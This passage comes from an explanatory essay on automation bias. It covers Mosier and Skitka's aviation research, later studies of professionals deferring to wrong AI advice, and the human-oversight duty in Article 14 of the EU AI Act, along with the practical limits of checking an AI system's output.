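In that report, Mosier and colleagues argue that designers should treat an autonomous system as a member of the team. Some researchers had objected that a machine can't be a teammate because it does not think or feel as a person does. Mosier and colleagues reply that a machine only needs to have the knowledge that teamwork requires and behave as a good teammate would, so designers can borrow from research on human crews.

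Good crews share an understanding of their task, their situation and each other's roles. To work the same way, a machine would have to show its current state, goals and assumptions, and have some model of what the pilot intends. Communication would go both ways, perhaps by speech, so that a pilot could question the system or give it missing information. Crew members also monitor each other. Airlines renamed the non-flying pilot the "pilot monitoring" so that checking a colleague's work would be a normal duty and not an insult. Similarly, the automation should flag an entry that does not fit the plan, and the pilot should be able to see when the automation is having problems.

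Pilots today often cannot see how close an autopilot is to its limits. When ice makes the lift on the two wings uneven, the autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew until it has almost no correction left. The crew may notice only then, when the problem is much worse. A human co-pilot making the same corrections would probably have told the crew earlier.

Under the report's principles, people have the authority to decide, but a fail-safe should prevent them from taking unsafe actions. These principles can conflict, because a fail-safe that wrongly blocks an action overrules the person who is supposed to be in charge.

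Mosier and Skitka had earlier proposed that people work less hard when they share a task with a computer, and calling the machine a teammate could encourage that. Mutual monitoring is supposed to prevent it, but Mosier and her co-authors propose this as a design principle, not as an experimental result. Skitka's pairs of students had caught no more errors than students working alone.

### From a shortcut to "over-reliance"

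The 1996 definition describes a process in which people use a shortcut instead of searching for information. As the term spread, it came to mean relying on a machine too much. In a 2011 medical review also titled *Automation bias*, Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt define it as the tendency to over-rely on automation. They report that most studies found better overall performance with decision aids, as Skitka had with her students, but that people often fail to recognise the new errors the aids introduce.

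The broader definition is harder to measure, because it requires a standard for how much reliance would be right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the solution that Goddard's group proposed. Researchers count "negative consultations", in which a person's judgment is correct until wrong advice changes it. This is a clear measure, but it leaves out anyone who accepts the machine's answer without forming a judgment first, which is the central case under the 1996 definition. (*Stuck on Suggestions* credits the concept to Mosier and Skitka but dates their work to 2018, apparently from a reprint.)

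Policy writers describe some parts of the original research more accurately than others. CSET's 2024 report describes omission and commission errors accurately, but it attributes the bias to excessive trust, whereas the students in Skitka's research followed an aid whose accuracy they underestimated. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates the evidence from aviation, which concerns automation without AI, from newer evidence on AI in areas such as medical diagnosis. Its opening definition of automation bias covers only people who discount contradictory information, though it later adds that users may also overlook signs of error.

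Jovchevski and colleagues quote the definition correctly but misreport the 1992 checklist experiment. They write that 75 percent of pilots shut down "the engine that was not on fire", but the figure refers to crews, who were choosing between two damaged engines, not between a burning one and a sound one.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias in Article 14, which covers high-risk AI systems, including some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under the current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must deliver these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of" automation bias, which the article describes as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output.

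This duty does not yet apply. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duty to these dates, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

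Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that awareness of automation bias is the right thing for the Act to require. As far as they know, the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and automation bias is the only one it names. They worry that providers will do no more than put a notice in the manual. Mosier and Skitka's results support that worry, since teaching people about automation bias errors only partly helped students and did not help professional crews.

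Laux and Ruschemeier also object that Article 14 places the duty on the provider, which designs the system, even though the deployer, the organisation that uses it, controls other causes of the bias, such as workload and training. They argue that courts could read the deployer's separate duty to appoint competent overseers as covering automation bias too.

Enforcement would be difficult in either case. A single wrong decision does not prove bias, because careful people also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might check time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps would expose an overseer who approved files without opening them, but not people like the students in the life-support experiment who opened every reading, kept their usual pace and still missed the conflict.

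Some decisions have no agreed right answer to compare them with. Suppose a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's selection rate is 75 percent of the men's, below a provider's fairness threshold of 80 percent. An overseer who approves the list may have deferred to the system or judged the selection fair on other grounds.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn of overcorrection. To be safe, a provider might design a system so that overseers reject too much good advice, and the resulting errors would harm the people the decisions affect. Research on "algorithm aversion" shows that some people already distrust algorithms that are more accurate than humans.

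Article 14 also requires at least two people to separately verify a match when a system identifies someone from biometric data, before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Checking separately matters because Skitka's pairs worked together, and each student could leave the gauges to the other. Separate checks avoid some of that problem, but both people still start from the same suggested match.

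### What happens when the AI is wrong?

Recent experiments show that professionals sometimes abandon correct judgments for an AI's wrong ones. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with and without AI advice and with and without time pressure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, an expert dropped an independent judgment in favour of the AI's answer. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 38, an automation bias rate of about 7 percent. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

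The 7 percent cannot be compared with the error rates from the 1990s, because those counted only the occasions when the automation failed, while the 560 estimates include ones for which the AI gave good advice. If the advice had been wrong a quarter of the time, for example, the 38 errors would be 27 percent of the estimates made with wrong advice.

It is also unclear whether the experts reasoned badly. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 errors as "strong" automation bias, in which a person considers the contrary evidence but follows the machine anyway, much like Skitka's "discounting". A sceptic could answer that an expert who is unsure of an estimate may be right to defer to a good system.

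Some arithmetic shows the force of this objection. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, a person is right 70 percent of the time, an AI is right 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Someone who always sides with the AI will give up a correct answer for a wrong one in

0.7 × 0.1 = 7 percent of cases,

and a wrong answer for a correct one in

0.3 × 0.9 = 27 percent.

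Accuracy rises from 70 to 90 percent, yet counting negative consultations would give the same 7 percent of "bias" as in the pathology study. The pathologists' changes look less sensible, since 38 hurt and 29 helped, but that difference could easily arise by chance.

Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, even if the person feels unsure. They imagine a loan officer who knows that an AI was trained on data with few gig workers but still accepts its verdict on an applicant with irregular income. Their argument is convincing when the person knows of a specific weakness. But a wrong outcome alone does not show that the trust was excessive.

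They find better evidence of strong automation bias in a 2024 trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues. Players saw a stranger's past choices, judged whether the stranger would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 percent cooperated without advice, compared with 44 percent when advice labelled as AI-generated encouraged them to. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect.

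Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc did not find automation bias in their work on public-sector decisions, although Laux and Ruschemeier list it among the demonstrations of the bias. In three Dutch experiments, the last with civil servants, people were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. One experiment did find selective adherence, in which people followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from a human or an algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern, perhaps because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm had made them more cautious. Comparing the two kinds of adviser does not show whether people relied on either one the right amount.

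The type of participant may explain some of the disagreement. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it gave specialists a task from their own work. Many of the others paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Three that used specialists on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence. (The counts are approximate, because the survey's breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten.) Lack of motivation can't be the whole explanation, because Mosier's airline pilots showed the bias in a simulated version of their own job.

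### Can a human check give false assurance?

An organisation whose overseers usually agree with the machine may believe it has a safeguard when it has little protection. CSET cites the British Post Office, which wrongly prosecuted 736 people who ran its branches because its faulty accounting system showed money missing. The system did not use AI, but people accepted its figures even though this meant believing that hundreds of postmasters had turned to theft and fraud.

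Law can add to the false assurance that human oversight gives. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a system can escape the EU AI Act's high-risk category if, among other conditions, its provider judges that it will not replace or influence an earlier human assessment "without proper human review". No authority has to approve that judgment before the system goes on sale. A provider that promises human review can therefore avoid the duties meant to make that review effective.

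Jovchevski and colleagues see the problem as moral as well as practical. Institutions keep a person involved in life-and-death decisions so that somebody weighs the reasons in each case. An overseer who sees contrary evidence and defers anyway can justify the decision only by saying that the system is usually right. They think this makes a resulting error worse than the same error by a machine that was openly given the authority to decide. A patient might reasonably care more about getting the right diagnosis than about who weighed the reasons. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is much better than people and nobody can check its answer.

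People may also defer to a decision aid without being biased. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of tools that predict reoffending but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their own professional risk. Making such people aware of automation bias would change nothing, since they already distrust the tools.

The main reply is that oversight can work if organisations design it properly. CSET calls automation bias a tractable problem and proposes changes to training, technical design and organisation. It compares the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose crews leaned towards trusting the machine, with the Navy's AEGIS system, whose crews leaned towards human judgment. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people. But CSET also describes harm in the AEGIS case from a bias against automation,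 so the way oversight is organised may change which errors people make without eliminating errors.

Tesla's 2023 recall of two million cars shows how weak a design fix can be. The recall made warnings more prominent and let the cars suspend automated steering for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. It included no training, and drivers could ignore some of the safety features. Regulators opened a new investigation within months.

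Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes research linking inaccurate AI to bad user decisions. The researchers concluded that an accurate system and brief training are not enough. They recommend testing people and the algorithm together, with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. These tests would show whether a particular human check catches errors, which a rule requiring the check cannot show.

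Two other proposals try to change how people think while using the system. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that people rely on AI less when they have to decide before seeing its answer. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest "defeaters", signals that a particular output may be unreliable. Unlike Skitka's "Verify" prompt, a defeater would appear only beside doubtful outputs. But users might then take the lack of a warning as proof that an output is sound, which would create a new kind of omission error.

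### Where the cockpit comparison fails

Mosier's pilots could compare a fire warning with the engine gauges in seconds, and Skitka's students knew that their gauges were always right. The comparison with AI is strongest where people have similar evidence to check it against, such as a driver who can see the road while the car steers. The findings on omission errors apply especially well to AI, since a reviewer who examines only the transactions that an AI flags will never see the frauds it missed.

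People overseeing AI often have no ready reference to check its output against. A pathologist can check a tumour-cell estimate only by making another one, which takes as long as doing the task. A loan officer never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Breakthrough Journal's *When the Machine Is Usually Right* points out that people who rely on AI-written code or analysis may not know how to check it at all.

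Jovchevski and colleagues argue that an error counts as automation bias only if the person had access to contrary evidence and could have recognised it with the expertise the role requires. An error does not count if checking would have been unreasonably burdensome. By this standard, many failures of AI oversight are not automation bias, and telling people to be more vigilant will not prevent them. For example, a small-business owner who cannot read code needs a test or a competent reviewer to catch errors in code written by an AI.

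Even when people can check, they may have good reason not to. Suppose an AI's answer is wrong with probability *e*, a check catches an error with probability *d*, an uncaught error costs *L*, and the check costs *c*. Checking is worthwhile only if

*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

If an error wastes two hours of work and a ten-minute check catches 90 percent of errors, checking saves time when the AI is wrong 10 percent of the time (an average of 10.8 minutes saved for 10 spent), but not when it is wrong 1 percent of the time (about 1 minute saved for 10 spent). A person who stops checking as the system improves may be using time well. The danger is that the overseer spends the time checking, while someone else, such as a patient or a loan applicant, bears most of the loss from an error.

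Designers can help by making an AI's answers easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than doing the task alone. In other research, explanations increased over-reliance, possibly because an AI's explanation comes from the same system as its answer. Mosier advises pilots to look for coherence among their instruments, which works because many of the readings come from separate sensors. An AI's wrong answer may be consistent with its explanation, so the overseer needs evidence from outside the system.

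People's ability to check an AI's work can also decline over time. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that pathologists who hand routine blood smears to an AI may lose the skill they need to recognise its mistakes. Mosier and Skitka's experiments could not detect such a loss because they measured people over a few simulated flights rather than years of work with the same system.
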